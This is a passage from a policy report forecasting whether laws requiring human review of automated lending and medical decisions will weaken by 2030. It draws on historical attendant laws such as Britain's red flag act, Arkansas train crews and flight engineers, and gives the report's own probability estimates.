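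Testing before launch can keep a bad system from reaching anyone, as the trial of software for diabetic eye disease was meant to do. It works best when conditions stay the same. A system that did well when tested on last year's applicants may do worse after a recession or a change in the application form, so testing has to continue after launch. Testing also can't find a system's errors if the test data contain the same errors.

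Under a liability rule, a lender would have to compensate everyone it wrongly refused, but it could choose how to prevent mistakes, whether with reviewers, audits or better software. Few people would claim, though. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant £300 and one victim in 50 sues successfully, the lender expects to pay £6 per mistake, so it would have little reason to spend £20 preventing one. Higher damages or claims on behalf of a whole group could make prevention worth the money.

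All three substitutes can improve accuracy, and liability also determines who is responsible for a mistake. But none guarantees that a refused applicant can speak to a person with the power to change the result. A legislature could sensibly replace prior approval with audits and liability while keeping review on request. This would count as a weakening on the review score even if decisions improved.

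### Competition and the gradual removal of reviewers

Human review might also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose a lender cuts each review from ten minutes to eight. Nothing goes visibly wrong, costs fall and customers get faster answers, so competitors do the same. After ten such cuts of 20%, a review takes about a minute. Each manager made a small, defensible change, and any lender that kept the ten-minute review would have been slower and more expensive than the rest.

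Competition doesn't always push companies to cut human review. Lenders have a reason to keep people on risky approvals, so the pressure to cut review is strongest for refusals, where the applicant usually can't see how little time a reviewer spent on the decision. People also remain heavily involved in many AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

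A legal requirement can stop competitors from cutting review to gain an advantage, because it binds all of them. But this works only if regulators can tell a ten-minute review from a one-minute one, and most of the statutes don't mention time. If reviews do shrink to a minute, the law will be easier to repeal, because a legislator could truthfully say that reviewers hardly ever change a decision.

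## Comparing older technologies that once needed a human attendant by law

American railroads once argued that firemen did nothing useful on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, but state laws still required them. Laws requiring a person to attend a machine are old enough to show how long such a requirement can last after the person is no longer needed.

A machine counts as no longer needing an attendant from the first year someone built or ran it for ordinary use without one. The delay lasts from that year until the law stops requiring an attendant for the machines most affected, even if employers or unions keep the job going.

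### The man who walked ahead

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required three people to attend a road locomotive, one of them walking at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. The Independent reports that horse-drawn carriage operators and the railways had lobbied hard for the Act, and that Parliament had heavy traction engines in mind.

Parliament dropped the national flag requirement in 1878, not in 1896 as the popular version has it, and let the attendant walk only 20 yards ahead of the vehicle, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. Local authorities could still require a flag, but the law did not specify its size. *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (Worcester People and Places, 2023) recounts that Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, had his young son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil.

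The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* then exempted light locomotives, those under three tons, from the old rules, which still applied to heavier ones. The Act exempted a new product, much as American regulators later did with autonomous diagnosis.

The starting date is debatable, because the attendant helped with horses and did nothing for the engine. The delay for light vehicles is 10 years if counted from 1886, when Karl Benz patented his car. Someone who thinks the attendant was never technically necessary would count from 1865 and get 31 years.

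### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A 1907 Arkansas law required a crew of six on freight trains of more than 25 cars, including a fireman and three brakemen. A 1913 law required a similar crew for moving cars around city yards. Both laws applied only to railroads with long lines, so all 17 railroads that operated solely within the state were exempt.

Railroads began using diesel locomotives on main lines in the 1930s. *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin*, a 1967 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, records that some railroads ran diesels without firemen before 1937, when the industry agreed with the firemen's union to keep the job in most service. Diesels could therefore run without a fireman by 1936 at the latest.

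The railroads called the firemen's job featherbedding, meaning paying people for unnecessary work. The unions replied that firemen kept a lookout, helped with repairs and could take over from a sick engineer. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators thought railroads could do without firemen in most cases, but rejected the claim that firemen did nothing.

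In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the arbitration law was temporary and did not override state crew laws, including those in Arkansas. Two years later, the Court upheld the Arkansas laws themselves. It found the safety evidence inconclusive, noting that accidents had increased from 1964 to 1966 while crews were shrinking, and left the decision to legislators and voters.

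Arkansas voters rejected repeal of the state's full-crew railroad laws in 1958, with 44.5% in favour (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Repeal of Full Crew Laws, Initiative 1 (1958)*). They rejected it again in 1970, with 45.9% in favour (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1970)*). In 1972 they approved it with 62.7%. The 1972 measure added an important promise to protect current employees' jobs and earnings (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*).

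Among the older cases, these votes come closest to testing whether familiarity weakens support for such laws. By 1967 diesels had replaced steam everywhere, yet support for repeal rose by only about 1 percentage point between 1958 and 1970. It then rose by 17 points in two years, after the measure's supporters offered to protect the workers' jobs. Higher turnout can't explain the result by itself, because the number of votes against repeal fell by about 71,000. But the job guarantee may not explain the whole increase, since other things may also have changed between the two campaigns.

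Two other states repealed their crew laws in November 1964. North Dakota's measure passed with 64.4% of the vote and continued job guarantees for some brakemen (Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Repeal Required Crew on Freight Trains, Initiative 3 (1964)*). California's passed with 61.0%, and the summary kept by UC Law SF (1964) mentions no such guarantee, so voters did not always insist on one. In 1966, New York repealed two of its three crew laws but kept the one requiring a fireman.

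### The third person in the cockpit

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the United States came to require flight engineers on large airliners. The DC-6, which was designed to fly without one, entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After several accidents involving four-engine aircraft, unions argued that heavier traffic, constant radio work and harder navigation were tiring pilots. In 1948 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on every airliner with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

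The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) abolished the weight rule in April 1965 and began setting the minimum crew for each new type of aircraft based on criteria that included workload. It approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots the same year. Airlines were just beginning to introduce jets with two-person crews, so years of experience with them can't explain the change.

The better-known decision came in 1981, when President Reagan's task force endorsed a two-person crew for a later version of the DC-9. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Reagan had appointed the task force after an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) that averted a walkout. But the task force was reviewing a certificate that the FAA had already granted, and the general requirement had ended 16 years earlier.

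Unions kept the third person in some cockpits after the law stopped requiring one. United Airlines flew the Boeing 737 with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1970 federal arbitrators accepted that two people should eventually be enough, but thought a third would improve safety while the aircraft was new. The third crew member stayed for another 11 years, a much longer overrun than that of Doctronic's first review stage in Utah.

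McLucas and colleagues found that pilots used to two-person crews tended to think them as safe as three-person crews, while pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt it. This apparent effect of familiarity is the best support for the familiarity theory among the older cases. However, it concerns people who worked with the system every day, and some of the doubters had colleagues whose jobs were at stake.

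### Two people on a freight train

American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal rule set a minimum. Some railroads later cut crews to one person. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes how the agency came to require two-person train crews. The agency proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Another court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in April 2024. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, which probably reflects good organisation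 by supporters as well as public opinion. Reuters links the rule to union pressure and to the 2023 derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio.

The rule is less strict than people usually say. Smaller railroads can keep established one-person operations if they notify the agency and adopt certain safety measures. They can also start new ones that carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need approval and must show that a one-person operation would be "as safe or safer".

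On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1. The National Taxpayers Union objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that no substantial data show a need for the second crew member. The locomotive engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule made by its predecessor.

Congress may make the requirement harder to remove. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to add a rail safety measure with a two-person crew mandate to a transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) then sent the amended bill to the full House by 62 votes to 2. If the bill becomes law, a future administration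 could not drop the mandate by withdrawing a regulation.

### Two pilots, one asleep

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The current text dates from 2012, but American rules already required a copilot on larger airliners in 1931. Manufacturers asked the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept.

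A study for the agency by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that this would be as safe. In one simulation, second pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the sensors the researchers examined could not match a person's ability to detect it. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their actions, and a colleague who has just woken up may be impaired for up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks are also a problem. Manufacturers had not supplied details of some planned systems, so the researchers couldn't judge how much those would help.

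EASA wants more research and new technology before going further with single-pilot operations, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) says the agency has turned its rulemaking towards "Smart Cockpits" but that pressure for smaller crews continues. The two-pilot requirement counts as a surviving rule. It can't show how long the law takes to change after technology replaces an attendant, because technology has not yet replaced the second pilot.

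### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 lets an automated system satisfy that requirement if national law allows it. Companies were already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars by about 2020. The United States never joined the treaty, so Arizona and California decided independently of it to let companies run such cars.

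The treaty amendment kept the requirement but changed what could satisfy it. The Healthy Technology Act would similarly let software count as a prescriber. The main calculation leaves out the treaty case because its dates still need to be confirmed in the United Nations' records.

### The median delay and how far it moves

| Rule | Made | Machine could do without the person | Outcome | Delay | What seems to have decided it |
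|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of light road vehicles, Britain | 1865 | 1886 | Ended 1896 | 10 years | A new product that the old law didn't suit |
| Six-person freight crews, Arkansas | 1907 | 1936 | Ended 1972 | 36 years | A public vote, with job protection |
| Flight engineer on heavy airliners, US | 1948 | 1947 | Ended 1965 | 18 years | A regulator's switch from weight to workload |
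| Two-person freight crews, US | 2024 | 2013 | Upheld 2026 | 13 years so far | Accidents and unions |
| Two pilots in airliners, EU | 2012 (current text) | Not yet | Kept 2025 | None yet | Lack of proof that one is as safe |

The three completed delays are 10, 18 and 36 years, with a median of 18. Two of the five rules (40%) are still in force. Of the four rules covering machines that could run without an attendant, one (25%) is still in force.

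With so few cases, each one has a large effect:

| Case dropped | Median delay | Share of rules still standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| British walker | 27 years | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Arkansas crews | 14 years | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Flight engineer | 23 years | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| US two-person crews | 18 years | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| EU two pilots | 18 years | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The median also excludes the American two-person rule because it hasn't ended. If it ended now, its delay would be 13 years and the median of the four would be 15.5. If its delay exceeded the Arkansas law's 36 years, the median would be 27.

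Other choices change the median about as much. Adding the road treaty, with a delay of two years, lowers it to 14 years. Adding California and North Dakota, at 28 years each, raises it to 28 but counts one national dispute three times. Counting the British delay from 1865 raises it to 31. The cases therefore support a range of one to three decades better than they support a single figure of 18 years.

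Even that range depends on the law having come first and the technology having caught up later. Two of the five rules, or three on the stricter reading of the British case, began when people could already do without the attendant. Legislators and regulators do remove attendants as machines improve, but they sometimes add them back after an accident.

### Why human review may not follow the same path

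All five rules concerned physical safety, and most also protected somebody's job. None gave passengers or people living beside the track a right to contest anything. The attendants were there mostly to catch errors, so the rules are a better guide to laws that require human approval before a decision takes effect than to laws that offer human review on request.

Comparisons with older technologies such as trains may overstate how long the law will require human approval before an automated decision takes effect. A lender can usually reverse a refusal, so legislators can compromise by moving human review to after the decision. They could not do this with trains, because an appeal cannot undo a derailment, so any attendant they wanted had to be on board from the start.

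Another difference is that railroad workers and pilots had unions, knew exactly whose jobs a repeal would remove, and could strike. A review requirement that no organised group defends, as in lending, could disappear faster than the Arkansas law did.

The choice of cases is biased too. People remember the red flag rule because it looks absurd but rarely discuss dull rules that still work, so famous examples probably include too many repeals. They may also exaggerate how long repeal takes. Arkansas's laws are well documented partly because railroads challenged them all the way to the Supreme Court in 1911, 1916, 1931 and 1968, and a law that is challenged so often has probably lasted longer than most.

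The state crew laws counted in the 1967 Arkansas ruling would be a better sample. The ruling listed seven states with laws for freight trains on main lines, 15 with laws for passenger trains, and 27 that had neither passed a crew law nor authorised a regulator to make one. Tracing every listed law to its repeal would give a base rate that didn't depend on which disputes became famous. Some of the repeals are obscure. Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to train crew size* (1983), for example, repealed that state's law in a single sentence.

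The burden of proof seems to have mattered more than familiarity. In 1968, when the evidence on train crews was inconclusive, the railroads had to show that the Arkansas laws were unreasonable, and they lost. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration expected evidence that a second person was needed. It still found no proof that one person was less safe than two, and the proposed requirement failed. Since 2024 the largest railroads have had to prove that one person is at least as safe, as aircraft manufacturers must in Europe.

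AI laws could place the burden of proof on either side. When evidence is thin, a requirement for a doctor's review stays if a hospital must prove that its software is as safe alone as with a doctor, but is removed if the doctors' association must prove that review prevents harm. A bill that shifts the burden of proof may therefore be an earlier sign of weakening review requirements than a bill that repeals them.

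## Turning the record into probabilities

A forecast about human review can be tested if it specifies a law, a date and a source for checking the outcome. The questions below cover the period from early December 2026 to 31 December 2030. Their probabilities, like the review score, are this report's own estimates, and another forecaster could reasonably differ by ten percentage points on most of them.

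### Counting past changes

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For human review requirements, it is the number of times the rules were weakened divided by the number of years they were in force.

| Rule | Years counted | Weakenings | Strengthenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European rule, from the French law in force in 1980 to Article 22 | 47 | 1 (the 1995 directive) | 1 (the GDPR) |
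| Britain's version, since Britain left EU law behind in 2021 | 6 | 1 (the 2025 Act) | 0 |
| Colorado's AI acts, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 (the 2026 replacement) |
| EU consumer credit directive, since 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform Work Directive, since 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60.5** | **2** | **2** |

Two weakenings in 60.5 years is 3.3% a year. The chance of a weakening within four years is 1 minus the chance that the rule survives all four, which is 1 − 0.967⁴, or about 13%. A yearly chance of 4% would give 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%.

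The result depends heavily on which changes and years are counted. The 1995 directive required less than the French law, but it also brought the rule to countries that had none. If the directive isn't counted as a weakening, the four-year probability falls to about 6%. Adding Brazil's law and the FHA's underwriting rule, whose dates still need confirming, raises it to about 21%. Counting only from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, leaves one weakening in 22 years and gives 17%. The period since 2018 deserves more weight because governments have had more automated decisions to argue about.

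The older transport rules give a lower figure, with three endings in about 130 years, or 9% over four years. But those rules ended completely, whereas Britain's reform left a right to human review in place. A repeal rate for statutes in general would not count changes like Britain's, which are the most likely kind here.

The table also leaves out new requirements, which have been appearing much faster than old ones have weakened. Since 2024, at least nine American states have passed laws that allow only clinicians to make some insurance denials. These laws are too recent and too similar to one another to be much evidence of how long such requirements last, but they matter for any forecast of whether requirements for human review will weaken overall.

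### Decisions already on the calendar

A rule is much more likely to change in a year for which a legislature has scheduled a decision about it, and a constant yearly chance does not account for this.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's act and California's privacy regulations take effect |
| 3 January 2027 | A new Congress begins, and bills that the old one didn't pass lapse |
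| Early 2027, possibly later | The European Parliament settles its position on Article 22 |
| 1 July 2027 | California's SB 947 takes effect |
| October 2027 | Doctronic's exemption in Utah ends, if the state extended it for the full 12 months |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's oversight duty starts for hiring and credit |
| January 2028 | Colorado's Attorney General starts reporting yearly on enforcement |
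| November 2028 | Americans elect a new president |
| June 2029 | EU citizens elect a new Parliament |
| By August 2029 | Britain holds a general election |
| 1 January 2030 | Colorado firms lose their 60 days to fix a violation |

### The estimates

The probabilities below are rounded to the nearest five percentage points. All the questions run to 31 December 2030 except the one on the AI Act.

| Question | Estimate | What settles it | What would move it most |
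|---|---|---|---|
| Will an amendment or a CJEU ruling lower Article 22's review score for the decisions most affected? | 20% | The EU's Official Journal and CJEU judgments | Parliament accepting the Commission's wording on contracts |
| Will the EU adopt the looser reading of "necessary" in an article or a recital? | 55% | The Official Journal | Parliament voting to delete recital 38 |
| Will the EU postpone the AI Act's oversight duty for hiring and credit again, before 2 December 2027? | 30% | The Official Journal | A Commission proposal by March 2027 |
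| Will Britain narrow the right to human intervention further? | 20% | British statutes and regulations | Draft regulations defining meaningful involvement |
| Will Congress override any state's human review requirement, even temporarily? | 10% | Federal statutes | A bill with support from both parties that covers the use of automated decisions |
| Will Colorado's review score be lower than on 1 January 2027? | 25% | Colorado statutes, federal statutes and final court rulings | The outcome of xAI's lawsuit |
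| Will at least 15 US states let only clinicians deny insurance cover as medically unnecessary? | 65% | State statutes | The number of states that pass such laws in 2027 |
| Will a state other than Utah let AI issue prescriptions that no clinician approves beforehand? | 60% | A state's statute or signed agreement | Results from Utah once doctors stop checking renewals first |

None of the questions covers weakening in practice, because no published source could settle such a question. Colorado's yearly reports will give the number of enforcement actions but not how long reviewers spend on each file. If a regulator tested reviewers every year with cases containing known errors, a forecaster could ask whether the share of errors they caught would fall.

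### Article 22 and the talks after February

Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can't start until Parliament has a position. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, told a conference in November that he would ideally like it to have one in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, told the same conference that he expected Parliament to miss its February target, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. MEPs have to settle their differences over the GDPR changes, to which they have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that rates members on privacy.

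Other published forecasts are also about when the package will be finished rather than what it will contain. Privacy Laws & Business's *All onboard the EU data protection wagon?*, written before the summer of 2026, predicted that the package would probably not be finished until 2027.

The AI half of the same package provides a check on that date. It took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and the last 81 of those came after the negotiators had reached a deal. If the data half also took 81 days after a deal, it would need one by about 11 October 2027 to become law that year. A deal by then seems optimistic, because the data half has no August deadline. The end of 2030 allows much more time, and the Commission and the Council both want a law, so 85% is a fair estimate of the chance that one passes by then.

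The content is harder to predict, but early signs suggest the article will stay close to its present form. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier that month, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Committee drafts can change substantially before the full Parliament votes. The Council has also been fairly consistent. Its compromise text of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the right to human intervention and put the looser reading of "necessary" in recital 38, as the June draft did.

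If a law passes, a reasonable split is 15% for the looser reading in the article itself, 50% for the recital alone and 35% for neither. The calculation then runs:

- Looser article: 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%.
- Looser recital only: 0.85 × 0.50, or about 42%.
- Looser reading in either place: about 55%.

A recital would lower the review score only if the CJEU followed it in a binding ruling. In the Austrian phone contract case, the CJEU took three years to answer the Vienna court's questions, so a dispute under a law that took effect in 2028 would probably end after 2030. Assuming a 5% chance of an early ruling raises the estimate from 13% to about 15%.

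The possibility of a separate proposal adds the last few percentage points, bringing the estimate to 20%. The package's preamble mentions a coming "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the EU's digital rules that could lead to more amendments. Parliament's public file on the current proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, is the simplest place to follow its progress.

### A second delay to the AI Act

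The EU postponed the oversight duty once because companies said the technical standards weren't ready, and it could do so again. The Commission has shown little reluctance to reopen laws. It has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

If another delay also took 250 days, the Commission would have to propose it by about 27 March 2027 to finish by 2 December. If it has proposed nothing by then, the estimate should fall from 30% to perhaps 10% rather than zero, because the institutions can move faster in an emergency. A second delay would not lower the review score.

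### Britain's next step

For Britain, the rate since 2018 suggests a probability of about 17%, though there are good reasons to go higher or lower. One reason to go higher is that ministers can now narrow the right's reach by regulation, which is much easier than passing another Act.

But the government has just finished a reform that gave businesses most of what they wanted, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights is pressing for tighter rules. An election by August 2029 could bring in a government that is keener to cut regulation, or one that wants an AI bill. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the estimate of 20% stays close to the base rate.

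### Federal override of state laws

A president's order can't override state law the way a federal statute can. The executive order of December 2025 therefore told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and it singled out Colorado's, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The federal government later moved to intervene in xAI's suit against Colorado, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law.

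The administration mainly objected to rules on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado dropped in 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the right to human review helps the state present the new act as consumer protection. The act also defines the technology it covers without mentioning AI, so a federal law that overrode "AI laws" might not reach it unless that law defined the term broadly.

Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would suspend some of these laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covers laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A rule about who reviews a refused loan concerns how software is used,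 not how it is developed, so it would probably stay in force.

A Senate draft from September appears broader. It would override state AI laws while placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These drafts compete for attention with dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and most bills never pass.

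Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will write the next version once they take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible. To become law before January 2029, any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A compromise on dangerous models seems easier to reach than one that takes a right of appeal away from people who are refused loans.

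There is a 45% chance that Congress overrides some state AI laws by the end of 2030, and a 25% chance that such an override would reach human review, so the chance that Congress overrides state review rights by then is about 11%. Forecasters who treat news of federal pre-emption as the end of those rights are ignoring the chance that the override leaves them in place.

The question in the table includes a temporary override because a question only about the law on 31 December 2030 could miss one. For example, a three-year override that began in July 2027 would end in July 2030, so the answer would be "no" even though Coloradans had gone without the right for most of the period.

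### Colorado's own chances

Colorado's score could fall in three ways. Congress could override the requirement (10%), a court could permanently strike it down (5%), or the state legislature could weaken it (15%). The court figure is low because the new act dropped the discrimination duties that the federal government objected to most. The legislature figure is close to the base rate, although Colorado's legislators have already shown they are willing to revisit the subject by delaying one AI act and then replacing it.

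If the three were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 27%. They are somewhat correlated because a hostile federal government makes all three more likely, so 25% is a better estimate. The act's start on 1 January depends on the Attorney General completing the rules, which he adopted in November.

### Clinicians, insurers and prescribing software

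The forecast for insurance denials concerns new laws, so the number passed per year is a better basis than a survival rate. At least nine states had a clinician requirement by December 2026, and reaching 15 would take six more in the 2027 to 2030 legislative sessions.

| New states per year | Expected by the end of 2030 | Chance of at least six more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21% |
| 2 | 8 | 81% |
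| 3 | 12 | 98% |

The chances come from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events. States passed about three such laws a year from 2024 to 2026, but only two in 2026. The states most willing to act may already have done so. Weighting the three rates at 30%, 45% and 25% gives a chance of 67%, or 65% to the nearest five points. At least one more state is nearly certain to pass a law, since the chance is 98% even at the slowest rate.

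Prescribing has no useful base rate, because Utah is the only case. A 20% chance each year that some other state follows would give a 59% chance over four years. Companies that have built the software have a strong incentive to look for a second state, and a shortage of doctors gives rural legislators a reason to consider it. But the obstacles are considerable. Utah's own medical board wanted the pilot suspended, and doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal about seven months after the pilot began.

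Some states are moving the other way. Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that in 2026 Colorado's legislature sent the governor separate bills on AI in health care and on restricting AI in psychotherapy. A single serious injury in Utah could lower the estimate below 40%, while a year of good results without prior checks could raise it above 75%.

### Two events in sixty years

The base rate is imprecise because it rests on only two weakenings in 60.5 years. A standard 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.4% to 12%, which puts the chance of at least one weakening over four years between about 2% and 40%. The interval also depends on the count being correct, and a scorer who disagreed about the 1995 directive would count one weakening instead of two.

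Because the counts are small, specific evidence should outweigh the base rate where it exists. A European Parliament vote on Article 22 will be better evidence than the record of the previous 47 years. Little is scheduled in Britain, so the estimate there still depends mostly on the base rate.

### Linked events

Multiplying probabilities is safe only when knowing the outcome of one event wouldn't change the forecast for another. The estimated chance of weakening is 20% for Article 22, 20% for Britain's rule and 25% for Colorado's. If these were independent, the chance that all three rules weaken would be 1%, and the chance that at least one does would be 52%.

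The rules probably wouldn't weaken independently, because a recession could persuade governments everywhere to cut the cost of regulation. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a push, and that each rule would then have a 50% chance of weakening. The original estimates would then imply chances of 10%, 10% and about 17% without a push.

| Outcome | If independent | With a shared push |
|---|---|---|
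| All three weaken | 1% | 3% |
| At least one weakens | 52% | 46% |

The shared cause makes a general retreat about three times as likely, but it also raises the chance that nothing happens at all. A forecaster who ignored it would underestimate both. The same applies to the states' insurance laws, since one scandal could prompt six of them and one federal statute could stop them all.

### If capability arrives sooner

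AI may improve faster than these estimates assume, which would affect some questions far more than others. The 60% for prescribing is a weighted average of 50% if medical AI improves at a moderate pace and 75% if it improves much faster, with a 40% chance of the faster pace. Someone who expects rapid progress might raise that chance to 80%, which would raise the estimate to 70%.

In Colorado, faster progress could mean that fewer reviews count as "commercially reasonable", without changing the score of 7. It could also lead legislators to add requirements, as several states did after insurers began using AI widely. Faster progress should hardly change the estimate for Article 22 before Parliament votes, because the disagreement there is over what "necessary" means.
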